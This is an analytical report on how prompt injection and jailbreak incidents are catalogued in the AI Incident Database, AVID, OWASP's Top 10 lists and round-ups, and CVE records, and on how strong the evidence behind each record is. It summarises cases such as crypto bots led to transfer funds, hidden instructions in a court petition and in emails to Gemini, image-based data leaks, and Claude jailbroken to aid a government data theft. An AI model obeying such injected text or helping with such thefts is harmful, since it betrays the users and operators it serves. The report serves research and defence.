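AIXBT, a bot that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets, had access to a wallet that lost 55.5 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum network), worth about $106,000, on 18 March 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, someone reportedly got into the bot's secure dashboard at 2 a.m. UTC and queued two fraudulent prompts instructing it to transfer the money. This sounds like prompt injection with documented harm, the rarest and most valuable kind of record for a dataset of real exploits.

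The only report attached to the incident suggests otherwise. In Cryptonews' *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH* (2025), the bot's maintainer, who goes by rxbt, denies that the attack involved manipulating the AI. According to the article, the breach was in the system's administrative controls, not the agent's decision-making. The maintainers responded by moving to new servers, replacing keys and suspending access to the dashboard, which fits that account.

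Other coverage is less clear. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the maintainer said the attacker reached the wallet through malicious prompting. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes a post from the bot's own account saying it "got baited" into sending the money. The post is poor evidence because the same account seems to have given the loss as 30 ETH, and because a language model asked about its own mistake will produce a plausible story whether or not it has access to the facts. The maintainer is a better source, but he had a commercial reason to say that his agent hadn't been fooled, and none of the three articles cites an independent investigation.

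According to the maintainer, this was an ordinary account compromise. The dashboard was the operator's own channel, so an agent should obey it. The failure was that a stranger could get in. The exposed ClawdBot interfaces had the same problem.

The language model may even have had no part in the theft. Cryptonews writes that the attacker queued prompts, but Protos quotes rxbt as saying that he queued "2 malicious replies". Those may have been finished messages that the account simply posted and a trading platform then acted on. If so, the case for calling this an AI incident would be weaker, since Atherton and McGregor tell editors to separate the AI's role from ordinary cybersecurity failures. However, the record is older than version 2 of their guide, and they don't require editors to go back over old records one by one.

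The record's other labels don't distinguish the incident from a real prompt injection. A program assigned it to "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", a category in an MIT classification of AI risks that would also fit a real injection. The title includes the phrase "fraudulent prompts". Somebody who filtered by that category, or searched titles for "prompts", would count AIXBT as a successful injection and find out otherwise only by opening the article.

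### Counting the injection records

The editors publish a list of new incidents every three months. From November 2025 through July 2026 they added 365, numbered 1254 to 1618. Only one of the 365 titles, as the lists gave them on 2 February, 5 May and 11 August 2026, contains the phrase "prompt injection", and no other title contains the word "injection". It belongs to Incident 1497, listed by Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*, in which a petition filed in a Brazilian labour court contained a hidden injection reportedly meant to manipulate Galileu, apparently an AI tool used by the court.

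One in 365 is clearly too low, because some titles describe an injection without using the term. In Incident 1556, a user of X reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok, the platform's chatbot, transfer $200,000 in tokens. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, appears to list the same event as *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Its machine-written summary gives the loss as between $150,000 and $200,000. In Incident 1510, Meta's AI support bot reportedly enabled takeovers of well-known Instagram accounts. This closely resembles the guide's example of the support chatbot, and it is similarly unclear whether the bot was tricked or merely had too much power.

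Counting both brings the total to three, or 0.8% of the 365. Including jailbreaks would add Incident 1430, from the list for February to April 2026. In that incident, somebody reportedly jailbroke Anthropic's model Claude to help steal Mexican government data.

The nine months cover about a fifth of the incident numbers issued so far. In early November 2026 the front page of the AI Incident Database showed Incident 1814. At least two records outside the period use the phrase "prompt injection". The Cline release has it in its description, and *Incident 352*, about the remote-work Twitter bot of 2022, has it in its title. The only detail in Incident 352's description is that users made the bot repeat or generate any phrases they liked, and the record lists one person, Stephan de Vries, as the harmed party. Under version 2, an offensive output counts as an incident only if it has some further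 consequence, so an editor today might want more evidence of harm before giving the bot a number.

| Incident | Event | Where "prompt injection" appears | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 352 | September 2022: Twitter users take over a recruitment startup's bot | Title | Exploited |
| 1003 | March 2025: AIXBT's wallet loses 55.5 ETH | Neither title nor description | Probably not an injection |
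| 1497 | May 2026: hidden text in a Brazilian court petition | Title | Attempted |
| 1510 | May 2026: Meta's support bot and Instagram accounts | Not in the title | Exploited, if it was an injection |
| 1556 | May 2026: Morse code prompt and a trading bot | Not in the title | Exploited with documented harm |
| 1680 | February 2026: tampered Cline release | Description | Exploited, with the injection inferred |

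The grades are judgments based on the records and coverage, and the database has no field for them. Its field for victims combines "harmed or nearly harmed" parties, so users can't filter it to separate thefts from near misses.

A fuller count would use the AI Incident Database's Discover page, which *Apps and Summaries* describes as an instant search of incident text and metadata. Searching there for "prompt injection" should catch the Cline record, which a title search misses. It could also return articles that mention injection only in passing, and it would still miss incidents where neither the journalist nor the editor used the term. Searches for "hidden instructions", "hijacked", "manipulated" and "tricked" would find some of these, but would also return many more false matches to read through. Any count needs a date, because the editors revise titles and merge records after publication.

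Even so, prompt injection is rare in this collection. In the batch from May to July 2026, the editors put 27 of 148 new incidents under scams, impersonation and fraud, and 25 under political influence operations. Eleven involved AI agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse, including the three possible injections.

### How events reach the editors

Much of this scarcity comes from the inclusion rule, since most published work on prompt injection consists of demonstrations. The rest depends on what becomes public. In 2022 McGregor and colleagues noted that most of their incident reports came from the popular press. The current guide prefers primary documents, such as a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure, when they clearly establish the event and are accessible to readers. But someone has to publish these documents first, and a company whose assistant has leaked a customer's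 email may not want to.

The injection records fit this pattern well. The Twitter bot was hijacked in public view, and the Morse code message was posted on X. The court petition was part of a legal case, Cline's code and releases were open to anyone, and the stolen Instagram accounts belonged to people whose followers would notice. An injection that copied a law firm's inbox would leave no such traces, and a firm that discovered it might tell only the vendor. The six records are therefore decent evidence of which attacks outsiders can see, but weak evidence of where attackers concentrate.

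Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent rich countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and reporting in English, and to underrepresent harm inside private organisations. They warn researchers that a lack of records is not evidence that a sector or country has no incidents. In the roundup for February to April 2026, Atherton calls the record a fraction of what happens and describes searching news from Southeastern Europe for events that the database had missed.

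Such searches can sharply change the number of incidents recorded. Coverage of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search local news there and work backwards through older stories. As a result, about 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, and Atherton cautions against reading the cluster as a measure of how often harm occurs there. Incident numbers also do not follow the order in which events happened. Atherton's list for the batch that ended in January 2026 includes a deepfake from an Indian election campaign in February 2020.

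The three roundups describe no comparable search for prompt injection. If an editor spent a few weeks searching security blogs and court records for injections with real victims, the count would probably grow several-fold. To anyone who plotted incidents by the date they were added, the increase would look like a wave of new attacks.

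## The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID)

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US nonprofit, runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which collects ways AI systems fail, whether or not the failure has hurt anyone. A researcher's test with no victim can therefore be a full record in AVID, while the AI Incident Database would treat it as an issue at most. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines an AI vulnerability broadly enough to cover unintentional failures, such as demographic bias in a dataset, as well as flaws that an attacker could exploit. AVID has many more records connected with prompt injection than ATLAS or the AI Incident Database, but most of them are automated tests of a language model outside any product.

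### Reports and vulnerabilities

AVID has two classes of record, reports and vulnerabilities. According to AVID's *Database* page, which lists all the records, a report documents one concrete occurrence of a failure, with evidence, and a vulnerability describes a recurring failure mode. For example, if a researcher got a mail assistant to leak a password, a report would document that leak. The assistant's general tendency to follow instructions in emails would be a vulnerability, which later reports could reference. In *Introducing AVID v0.1*, which announced the first release, AVID co-founder Majumdar compared vulnerabilities to CVE entries and described a report as one example of a vulnerability occurring.

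The older records follow this scheme loosely. AVID lists 39 vulnerabilities, all with numbers from 2022 or 2023, and several are single events, such as a security robot that drove into a fountain. Others have the same title as a report. For example, a finding about getting ChatGPT to run code appears as both a vulnerability and a report. Only one of the 39, a case of code execution in a program called MathGPT, has "prompt injection" in its title.

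Each report also has one of four types. An issue is a qualitative finding from one or a few samples, and an advisory is a qualitative finding from several incidents. A measurement has data and a metric, and a detection is a measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical. AVID ranks these types by how quantitative the evidence is, regardless of whether the attacker was real. A single real theft through a mail assistant would probably be an issue, the lowest type, while 256 automated laboratory tests count as a measurement. The AI Incident Database uses "issue" in a different sense.

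### The 2026 rebuild

AVID used to cover every kind of machine learning. In 2026, Majumdar announced in *What's New in AVID* that it would cover only general-purpose AI: open-weight generative models, closed services such as ChatGPT, developer tools and libraries, and the applications and agents built with them. AVID kept its older records as legacy entries. Majumdar argues that many consequential failures now happen at the level of the whole system. One of his examples is a prompt injection in GPT Academic, an open-source program for working on academic papers with language models.

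The release added 277 reports but no vulnerability records. AVID has suspended new ones because, Majumdar explains, the field has no broadly agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. He wants to work one out with other organisations. The pause is defensible, since a definition covering both prompt injections and biased datasets will be hard to agree on. But AVID used vulnerability records to group reports of the same weakness. Without them, one test on six models produces six separate reports, and three reports about the coding assistant Cline have no parent record linking them.

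AVID has also made it much easier to add reports. Contributors to the first release filled in a form or proposed a change on GitHub. AVID's software can now import ATLAS case studies and CVE entries, which creates some overlap with those catalogs, and it can draft a report from a URL. Majumdar's announcement describes the new scope and sources but doesn't include a standard of evidence for reports.

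The other main change is in how AVID classifies records. It originally sorted every record by its own taxonomy, which has three risk domains (security, ethics and performance) and six stages of development, from business understanding to deployment. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* now treats that scheme as one of several. Records can also include ATLAS techniques or scores from CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. Organisations can add their own schemes in the format of MISP, a platform for sharing data about security threats.

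### Where the new reports came from

Majumdar names the sources of the 277 reports but doesn't say how many came from each. The list has since grown and includes 707 reports numbered for 2026, the latest dated 17 March. Their titles and order are clear enough to sort them by origin.

| Origin | Reports | Titles with "prompt injection" | What the reports cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with garak | 511 | 0 | Six models on their own |
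| Jailbreak tests by 0DIN | 66 | 3 | Mostly models' refusals |
| CVEs from Mileva's AI Security Digests | 58 | 2 | Flaws in named software |
| OpenClaw CVEs | 34 | 1 | Flaws in one agent |
| Contributed failures | 31 | 7 | Mostly AI coding tools |
| Scans with Inspect AI | 7 | 0 | Social bias in models |

The reports that did not come from garak or Inspect AI total 189. Adding the 88 garak scans of one model, Kimi K2, gives exactly 277. The release may have consisted of these two groups, although Majumdar also mentions Inspect AI.

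Garak is an open-source scanner that sends a model prepared attacks, called probes, and checks the replies automatically. Its results show how often a model follows hostile instructions, which is useful to someone choosing a model. They are weak evidence about a deployed product, because the product adds instructions, filters and permissions that can make the same attack harmless or disastrous. One family of probes covers leaks of the kind that Embrace the Red demonstrated on Google Bard, in which the model writes an image address containing private data. Nothing leaks until an application loads the image. The samples can also be very small. In AVID-2026-R0212, a score of 0% for a probe of this kind comes from two attempts.

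The seven new scans with Inspect AI, a framework for testing models, use the bias benchmarks BBQ and BOLD and do not cover prompt injection. Three older Inspect AI reports, from 2025, use a prompt injection benchmark, again on models without an application.

0DIN is Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI. Nearly all of its 66 reports describe jailbreaks, but the labels are inconsistent. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Prompt Injection via "Correction" Tactic* has prompt injection in its title but guardrail jailbreak in its summary, and AVID-2026-R0067 has the reverse. A search of either the titles or the full text would therefore mix the two attacks.

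AVID-2026-R0123 is much closer to what a collector of prompt injections would want. 0DIN's *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes the attack: an attacker emails instructions to a victim, who then asks Gemini to summarise her unread mail and gets a manipulated answer. According to Figueroa's *Phishing For Gemini* (2025), the researcher who reported it made Gemini add a false security warning to a summary. This was a demonstration of indirect injection in a widely used product.

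The CVE reports are better evidence about products, because each concerns named software and usually has a severity score, but few involve prompt injection. The 58 from Mileva's digests are mostly ordinary flaws in AI software, such as missing permission checks, and one title mentions only a Microsoft account. An exception is a flaw in the code editor Cursor that let a malicious documentation page make the agent write files on the user's machine. One of the 34 OpenClaw reports has "prompt injection" in its title, for a flaw that let a Slack channel's description reach the model's standing instructions. The title also mentions remote code execution, but OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) rates the severity at only 3.7 out of 10.

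The contributed reports have the highest share of prompt injections, with seven of 31 titles. Majumdar credits the reports to Mindgard, the security company Wiz and The Browser Company. Four of the seven describe injections in coding tools, one in Amazon's Kiro and three in Cline. Two describe ways around products meant to detect injections, which shows that a filter can miss hostile text but not that an assistant behind the filter would have obeyed it. The title of the seventh, "Data exfiltration via prompt injection", doesn't name the affected product, so readers have to open the report to find out which it is.

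### The GPT Academic record

AVID-2026-R0018 is the record for Majumdar's example (AVID, 2026). Its description field contains a title and a CVE number, and its details field explains the flaw. A plugin called manim runs the language model's code without a sandbox, so an attacker can write a prompt that leads to malicious code running on the server (remote code execution, or RCE).

This is direct injection at most. If the plugin's purpose is to run code that the model writes for the user, the model may have done what the operator intended. The record lists the missing sandbox as the root cause, and its weakness code, CWE-94, also refers to poor control over generated code. A strict dataset of prompt injections might reasonably leave the case out.

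The remaining fields are easier to judge beside those of AVID-2026-R0198, a garak scan of Kimi K2.

| Field | GPT Academic (R0018) | Kimi K2 scan (R0198) |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact type | System | Model |
| Developer | binary-husky | Moonshot AI |
| Deployer | binary-husky | Together AI |
| Metrics | None | 98 of 256 tests passed |
| Risk domain | Security | Security |
| Subcategory | Software Vulnerability | Adversarial Example |
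| Lifecycle stage | Deployment | Evaluation |
| CVSS score | 8.8 (high) | None |
| Weakness code | CWE-94 | None |
| Report type | Advisory | Measurement |
| Date reported | 20 March 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The record lists the developer of GPT Academic as its deployer too, but anyone can run a copy, so the deployer field doesn't identify who was exposed. The CVSS score of 8.8 reflects an attack that works over the network, is easy to carry out, needs only a low-privilege account and could give the attacker full access to data. The score estimates how severe an attack would be, whether or not anyone has tried one. The record's type, advisory, doesn't fit AVID's own definition, because the record describes no incidents, let alone several. All 58 reports from Mileva's digests are labeled advisories, so AVID probably assigns the type by source.

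The date is when the CVE record became public. MITRE's *Prompt Injection Leading to RCE in binary-husky/gpt_academic Plugin manim* (2025) lists the CVE number as reserved on 6 November 2024, more than four months earlier, so somebody must have known of the flaw by then. AVID's text refers to "versions prior to the fix", but the CVE record lists every version up to the latest as affected. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Leading to RCE in Manim Plugin* (2025) describes the flaw as not yet patched. Someone who relied on AVID alone would wrongly assume that an update had fixed it.

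The Kimi K2 record lists no affected product or severity score. Its test results are labelled inconsistently, with a heading that refers to a count of failures and a column labelled "passed". AVID's pages show high scores in green and a score of zero in red, so "passed" is the correct label. Of the 256 injections, 98 therefore failed and 158 succeeded, though no one lost data or control of a server in the test. The detector is called AttackRogueString, so it presumably checks for a phrase that the attacker told the model to produce.

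The result also depends heavily on the probe. Kimi K2 resisted 38% of the attacks in that scan, but 15% in AVID-2026-R0200 and 89% in AVID-2026-R0199, which use two other probes from the same family. It resisted 84% of attacks that hid instructions in other text, the pattern behind indirect injection (AVID-2026-R0161). When the surrounding task was translation, it resisted 21% of attacks with French as the target language (AVID-2026-R0165) and 33% with Chinese (AVID-2026-R0166). Quoting only one of these figures could make the model look either highly resistant to prompt injection or barely resistant at all.

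### No field for exploitation

Neither record has a field for whether a real attacker has used the flaw. The lifecycle stage "Deployment" in the GPT Academic record only places the flaw in a finished system. AVID could have included the exploitation status in this case, because MITRE's CVE record has a label from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that gives it as "poc" (proof of concept). AVID copied the description, severity score and weakness code from the CVE data, but not that label.

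Tom's Guide reports that Google had no evidence of attacks using the Gemini flaw in the wild, so the case counts as demonstrated. AVID could add such a grade through its taxonomy library, but someone would have to read the sources for each report.

AVID has no report of the flaw that Adnan Khan found in Cline, which is the best candidate for an exploited injection in a coding tool. It has three other Cline reports, all dated August 2025, and its list extends to five weeks after Khan published his finding.

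### Counting the injection reports

Among the 707 reports, 13 have "prompt injection" in the title. Two of these are 0DIN reports on several models at once, and two concern products that detect injections. The other nine appear to describe injections into applications. At least two more reports describe such injections without using the phrase in their titles. The title of AVID-2026-R0017, on another GPT Academic plugin, mentions only code injection, but its details attribute the flaw to prompt injection. An OpenClaw report describes folder names that reach the model's prompt unfiltered. As of 17 March 2026, AVID had at least 11 reports of prompt injection in applications, and none of their titles mentions a victim.

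Including scans raises the total from 13 title matches to as many as 213. Seventy garak reports use probes from the two families designed for direct and hidden injection, which brings the total to 83. Another 40 use web injection probes, and 90 use probes that disguise text in encodings such as Base64 and have names beginning with "Inject". More than nine tenths of the 213 come from running the same few dozen tests on six models.

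These counts can't show whether attacks are becoming more common. The year in a report's number is the year AVID added it. AVID-2026-R0018, for example, describes a flaw that has a 2024 CVE number and became public in 2025. The date field is not much better, since 60 of the 66 reports from 0DIN are dated 19 February 2026, including the one on the Gemini flaw, which Figueroa had published seven months earlier.

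## OWASP's Top 10 lists and incident round-ups

Most records in ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and AVID concern a particular attack, harm or test, while each entry in OWASP's Top 10 lists covers a class of risk. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications has one entry for prompt injection, however many attacks occur. OWASP publishes the lists to help developers and security teams decide what to protect against first. It also publishes round-ups of selected cases, which are more useful to someone collecting exploits.

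### What LLM01:2025 contains

Prompt injection (LLM01:2025) is the first entry in the edition of the Top 10 that OWASP (2024) released in November 2024. The entry has a definition, seven kinds of defence, nine example scenarios and a list of references.

OWASP defines prompt injection as user prompts changing a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. This is broader than most definitions, partly because OWASP treats jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, while Vassilev and colleagues define them separately. Under OWASP's definition, nearly all of the 66 reports that AVID took from 0DIN would count, not only the three with "prompt injection" in their titles. The definition also doesn't require an attacker, so a user whose prompt accidentally causes unintended behaviour has made a direct injection.

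The scenarios are short, most of them one or two sentences long.

| No. | Scenario | Route | Link to a real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker makes a support chatbot search private data and send emails | Direct | None |
| 2 | Hidden text on a web page leaks a conversation through an image address | Indirect | None |
| 3 | Job advert contains an instruction meant to expose AI-written applications, and an applicant's AI tool follows it | Indirect | None |
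| 4 | Attacker alters a document that an application retrieves | Indirect | None |
| 5 | Attacker injects prompts into an email assistant | Not stated | CVE-2024-5184 |
| 6 | Résumé with instructions split into parts wins a recommendation | Indirect | None |
| 7 | Image contains a hidden prompt | Not stated | None |
| 8 | Meaningless-looking string of characters gets past safety measures | Not stated | None |
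| 9 | Several languages or an encoding get instructions past filters | Not stated | None |

None of the nine scenarios names a product, and only the fifth has an identifier that leads to a documented flaw. The second describes the trick that Embrace the Red demonstrated on ChatGPT and Google Bard, but doesn't mention either product. The references in the web version, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, don't help match scenarios to cases because they are in a separate list that the scenarios don't cite. The first item on that list is about flaws in ChatGPT plugins.

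This is fine for teaching, since a developer can learn from the résumé scenario whether or not it happened. For a dataset, the entry provides one lead, the email assistant scenario, which needs care because OWASP writes that an attacker "exploits" the assistant in the same present tense it uses for the invented-sounding scenarios around it. The CVE number is evidence that somebody reported a flaw, but the scenario gives no evidence that anyone was attacked.

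### How prompt injection came first

In their letter in the 2025 edition, the project leaders describe brainstorming sessions, voting and feedback from people who work on the security of language model applications. They cite recent incidents as a reason for adding an entry other than prompt injection, but mention no count of incidents behind the ranking. Prompt injection's first place therefore reflects practitioners' judgment that it is the most important risk, not how often attacks happen.

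OWASP first used incident data in its ranking in the next edition, published in August 2026. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built text classifiers to assign the records to risks, and 6,639 had enough detail to be assigned. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter, because the project leaders wanted to keep one noisy year of data from overriding the vote.

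Prompt injection ranked first again in the new edition of OWASP's Top 10, which OWASP (2026) announced as drawing on thousands of real-world incidents. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on raw incident numbers alone.

The published weights don't fully explain how prompt injection stayed first. Suppose OWASP had used them to average each risk's positions in the vote and the data. Prompt injection was first in the vote and no higher than 11th in the data, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes sensitive information disclosure, which finished second, as the one entry on which the vote and the data fully agreed. If both ranked it second, its average would be 2, and it would have taken first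 place. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than positions, perhaps shares of votes and of incidents, or adjusted the order afterwards. ReversingLabs writes that the weighting determined every rank, which favours the first explanation.

"Incident" is also a loose word for these records, because a vulnerability database can include a flaw that nobody has used against a victim. Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached only 1618 by the end of July. If that was the harm database, and OWASP counted its incidents rather than its press reports, at least three quarters of the 7,714 records came from the vulnerability databases. The data also covers failures with no attacker, such as misinformation, meaning false output that somebody relies on. Misinformation ranked near the top of the incident data, although practitioners had put it near the bottom.

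### The low incident count

OWASP attributes the gap between the vote and the data to what it calls a defense effect. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the 2026 edition: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is probably partly true, because an attack that a filter stops seldom produces a public record, and the AI Incident Database's rules exclude most such attacks.

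But a low count can't confirm the explanation. As with ATLAS, unnoticed attacks and private fixes would also keep the count low, and many injection flaws never get a CVE number. OWASP would need figures on blocked attacks to tell these possibilities apart, and the companies that blocked the attacks have most of those figures.

The classifiers may have lowered the count too, because the categories overlap. Suppose hidden text in an email makes an assistant forward a customer's inbox to a stranger. The cause is prompt injection, the result is sensitive information disclosure, and the assistant's unnecessary power to forward mail is what OWASP calls excessive agency. A classifier that had to choose one category might choose one of the last two, especially if the record described the leak in detail and the cause only briefly. A classifier reading OSV's advisory on the Cline release, which gives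 a compromised publishing token as the cause, would have no reason to choose prompt injection. Michael Bargury of Zenity makes the related point in OWASP's announcement that when an agent has real tools and permissions, the failure becomes visible in what it does. Neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti reports whether a record could have more than one category, which could change prompt injection's position a great deal.

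Some commentators go further than OWASP's own wording and read the low count as good news. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the low count is a sign the defences are working, and Invicti agrees. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10 for LLM Applications, told the same outlet that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Both could be right if the effective defences are outside the model, such as in the permissions that limit what a compromised assistant can do, but the incident data isn't enough to resolve the disagreement.

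Some contributors also work for companies that sell protection for AI systems, such as Palo Alto Networks. That doesn't make their judgment wrong, and they probably see more attacks than most people, but it is a reason to treat the vote as expert opinion rather than a substitute for counting incidents.

### The list for agents and its exploit tracker

OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, after more than a year of work with input from over 100 contributors. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model used as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools to call and memory that lasts between sessions. The mail assistant above could fall under both, since it reads text like any other application but can also send mail.

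Entries in the agentic list are again classes of risk. ASI04, for example, is agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, which concern the outside tools and plugins an agent loads while running. But OWASP apparently also keeps a list of real cases. In an article reposted by Digitpatrox, the security company Koi mentions an OWASP "exploit tracker" arranged by agentic category and reports that the tracker cites two of Koi's findings under ASI04.

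Koi's main example under ASI04 shows why someone collecting prompt injection incidents couldn't import such a tracker whole. In September 2025, Koi found an npm package that posed as a connector to the email service Postmark and secretly copied every message to an attacker. This seems to be the fake email connector that ATLAS lists as an incident. The attack affected real users, but the package copied the mail itself, so the attacker didn't need to fool a model. Koi's article doesn't explain how OWASP chooses cases for the tracker or whether it marks researchers' demonstrations. Until OWASP's criteria are clear, readers can conclude very little from a case's absence from the tracker.

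### The exploit round-ups

The round-ups are short collections of recent cases, and OWASP lists five from 2025 and 2026.

| Period covered | Cases | OWASP's description of the selection |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | Not stated | Recent exploits involving or targeting generative AI, not exhaustive |
| March–June 2025 | Not stated | Documented exploits and research that uncovered vulnerabilities |
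| 1 January–11 April 2026 | 8, according to Claw Times | Major incidents, not exhaustive |
| 1 April–30 June 2026 | 6 | Selected incidents and technical disclosures |
| 1 July–30 September 2026 | Not stated | Selected major incidents and exploit disclosures |

The round-up for spring 2025 has the fullest account of the method. OWASP (2025) took its information from online sources and direct reports, and invited readers to submit cases through a form or a Slack channel. Each case has a summary of the impact, a breakdown of the attack, the relevant Top 10 entries and possible defences. The cases vary. The first is a jailbreak of GPT-4.1 through a poisoned tool, and the second is a voice deepfake scam aimed at banks, in which the criminals used AI but did not attack it.

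OWASP's incident round-ups have appeared irregularly, although OWASP (2026) writes in the introduction to the first one of 2026, published on 14 April, that the project has published a list of the last quarter's major incidents for two years. In 2025, OWASP called the series semi-regular. One instalment covered two months and the next covered four, and the list of round-ups has none for the second half of that year. The first two round-ups of 2026 overlap by 11 days, so a case from early April could appear in both.

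Claw Times, a site that covers AI agents, reports that the April round-up has eight incidents and maps each to the 2025 LLM list and the agentic list. It also calls the report comprehensive, which OWASP explicitly does not claim. The only selection rule in OWASP's introduction is that incidents be "major". A case can be major because many people lost data, the target was famous or the technique was new, and these criteria would produce quite different lists.

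One of the most prominent cases in the April round-up is the breach of Mexican government agencies, which the AI Incident Database lists as Incident 1430. According to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits, and exposed about 150 GB of sensitive data. This was a real attack with documented harm, but the attackers did not get in through the agencies' own AI systems. It belongs in a dataset of prompt injection only if the dataset includes jailbreaks, as OWASP's definition does.

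OWASP does not state in its introduction how many of the eight incidents have a CVE number, so a claim that only one does is unconfirmed. Counting the CVE numbers in the incidents' titles would not be enough to check it, because a title can omit a flaw's number. A collector would have to look up the software involved in each case. The round-up for July to September 2026 should make this easier, since OWASP includes any published CVE references there.

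The round-up for April to June 2026 looks like the most promising source of prompt injection cases. Its six cases involve browser agents, coding tools and AI integrations. OWASP traces the exposure to "ordinary inputs or delegated access" and advises defenders to keep track of where an agent's input came from. Ordinary input that takes control of an agent is close to a definition of indirect injection, but delegated access can fail without any injected text. Editors clearly selected the six cases, so they don't show how many attacks took place.

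### Rows and labels

Only the round-ups, and perhaps the tracker for agents, can supply entries for a dataset of exploits. Anyone building the dataset would need to check each case's original source, first to see whether it involved an injection and then to grade the evidence, because OWASP mixes research findings with real attacks. The connector that copied mail would not count as an injection under any definition, nor would the Mexican breach under a narrow one.

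The Top 10 lists supply labels for incidents and disclosures recorded elsewhere, and some independent trackers use them this way. A label needs its year because LLM03, for example, meant supply chain risks in the 2025 edition and means excessive agency in the 2026 edition. Prompt injection has kept its number, but OWASP has widened the entry to cover attacks through images and audio, instructions that persist in a system's memory, and the damage an agent can do. OWASP's April 2026 round-up uses the 2025 list and its July to September round-up uses the 2026 list, so readers have to convert the labels before comparing even OWASP's own cases. The labels also don't grade the evidence, so LLM01 would fit EchoLeak, which nobody is known to have exploited, as well as it fits the theft through a message in Morse code.

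The 6,639 classified records behind the 2026 ranking would be a much larger source than all the round-ups combined, but OWASP's announcement doesn't mention a public copy. If the project released one, its main value would be the categories the classifiers assigned, because the records came from databases that are already public.

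## CVE records and the catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities

OWASP took much of the data for its 2026 ranking from public vulnerability databases. These databases usually identify a flaw by its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same one. The CVE catalog is far larger than any catalog of AI attacks. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. Some CVE records concern prompt injection, but nobody has a reliable list of them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a much smaller catalog, Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), of CVEs that attackers have used.

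### How a flaw gets a number

The CVE Program authorises organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign CVE numbers and publish records. Many CNAs are vendors that cover their own products, and others are security companies, bug bounty firms or national response teams. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

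A researcher who finds that a mail assistant leaks data when it reads a hostile email has to approach the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, find another CNA to assign it a CVE ID. If the flaw is still private and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute procedure. For vendors that aren't CNAs, MITRE acts as the CNA of last resort and accepts requests from researchers when the vendor is unwilling or unreachable.

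A CVE record needs at least one affected product, the flaw's type or cause, a prose description and a public reference. The rules don't require the CNA to state whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

Two US government bodies add information afterwards. The standards institute NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies CVE records and can add its own severity score based on public information, but doesn't always do so. For example, NVD's *CVE-2026-42953 Detail*, on an ordinary memory flaw, shows the assigning CNA's score of 8.4 and a note that NVD has yet to provide an assessment. CISA adds a short assessment to many records, including a label for exploitation: "none", "poc" for a public proof of concept, or "active".

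### Why prompt injection fits badly

CVE numbers identify flaws in products, but a model's tendency to follow hostile text is a general behaviour that varies from one attempt to the next. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI flaws often exploit probabilistic systems, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can more easily number a specific failure in an application, such as a mail assistant loading images from any address the model writes.

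When many products are vulnerable because they rely on the same outside component, CVE rules require CNAs to number each product separately if the component can be used securely, but to assign only one number if it can't. In practice, CNAs number applications with prompt injection flaws separately. This is sensible because permissions and output filters can make the same model much safer in one product than in another. However, David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, and someone who took that to mean that no application can use a language model securely could argue that every injection flaw should share a single number.

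Under the rules, CNAs also should not treat a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Most bypasses of prompt injection filters would probably not qualify. ATLAS accepted Zenity's attack on a customer service agent that Zenity had built itself as a case study, but that attack probably wouldn't qualify for a CVE record either, because CNAs should not assign CVE IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available.

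CVE records can miss flaws in hosted services. CNAs must not refuse a CVE number solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI, and they must tag records for products that exist only as hosted services. But they must not assign a number to a flaw that nobody has disclosed or intends to disclose. The rules recommend disclosure if a flaw could cause significant harm or if people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk. Customers usually have nothing to install when a vendor repairs its own servers, so the vendor could decide that the flaw was minor, tell nobody, and stay within the rules.

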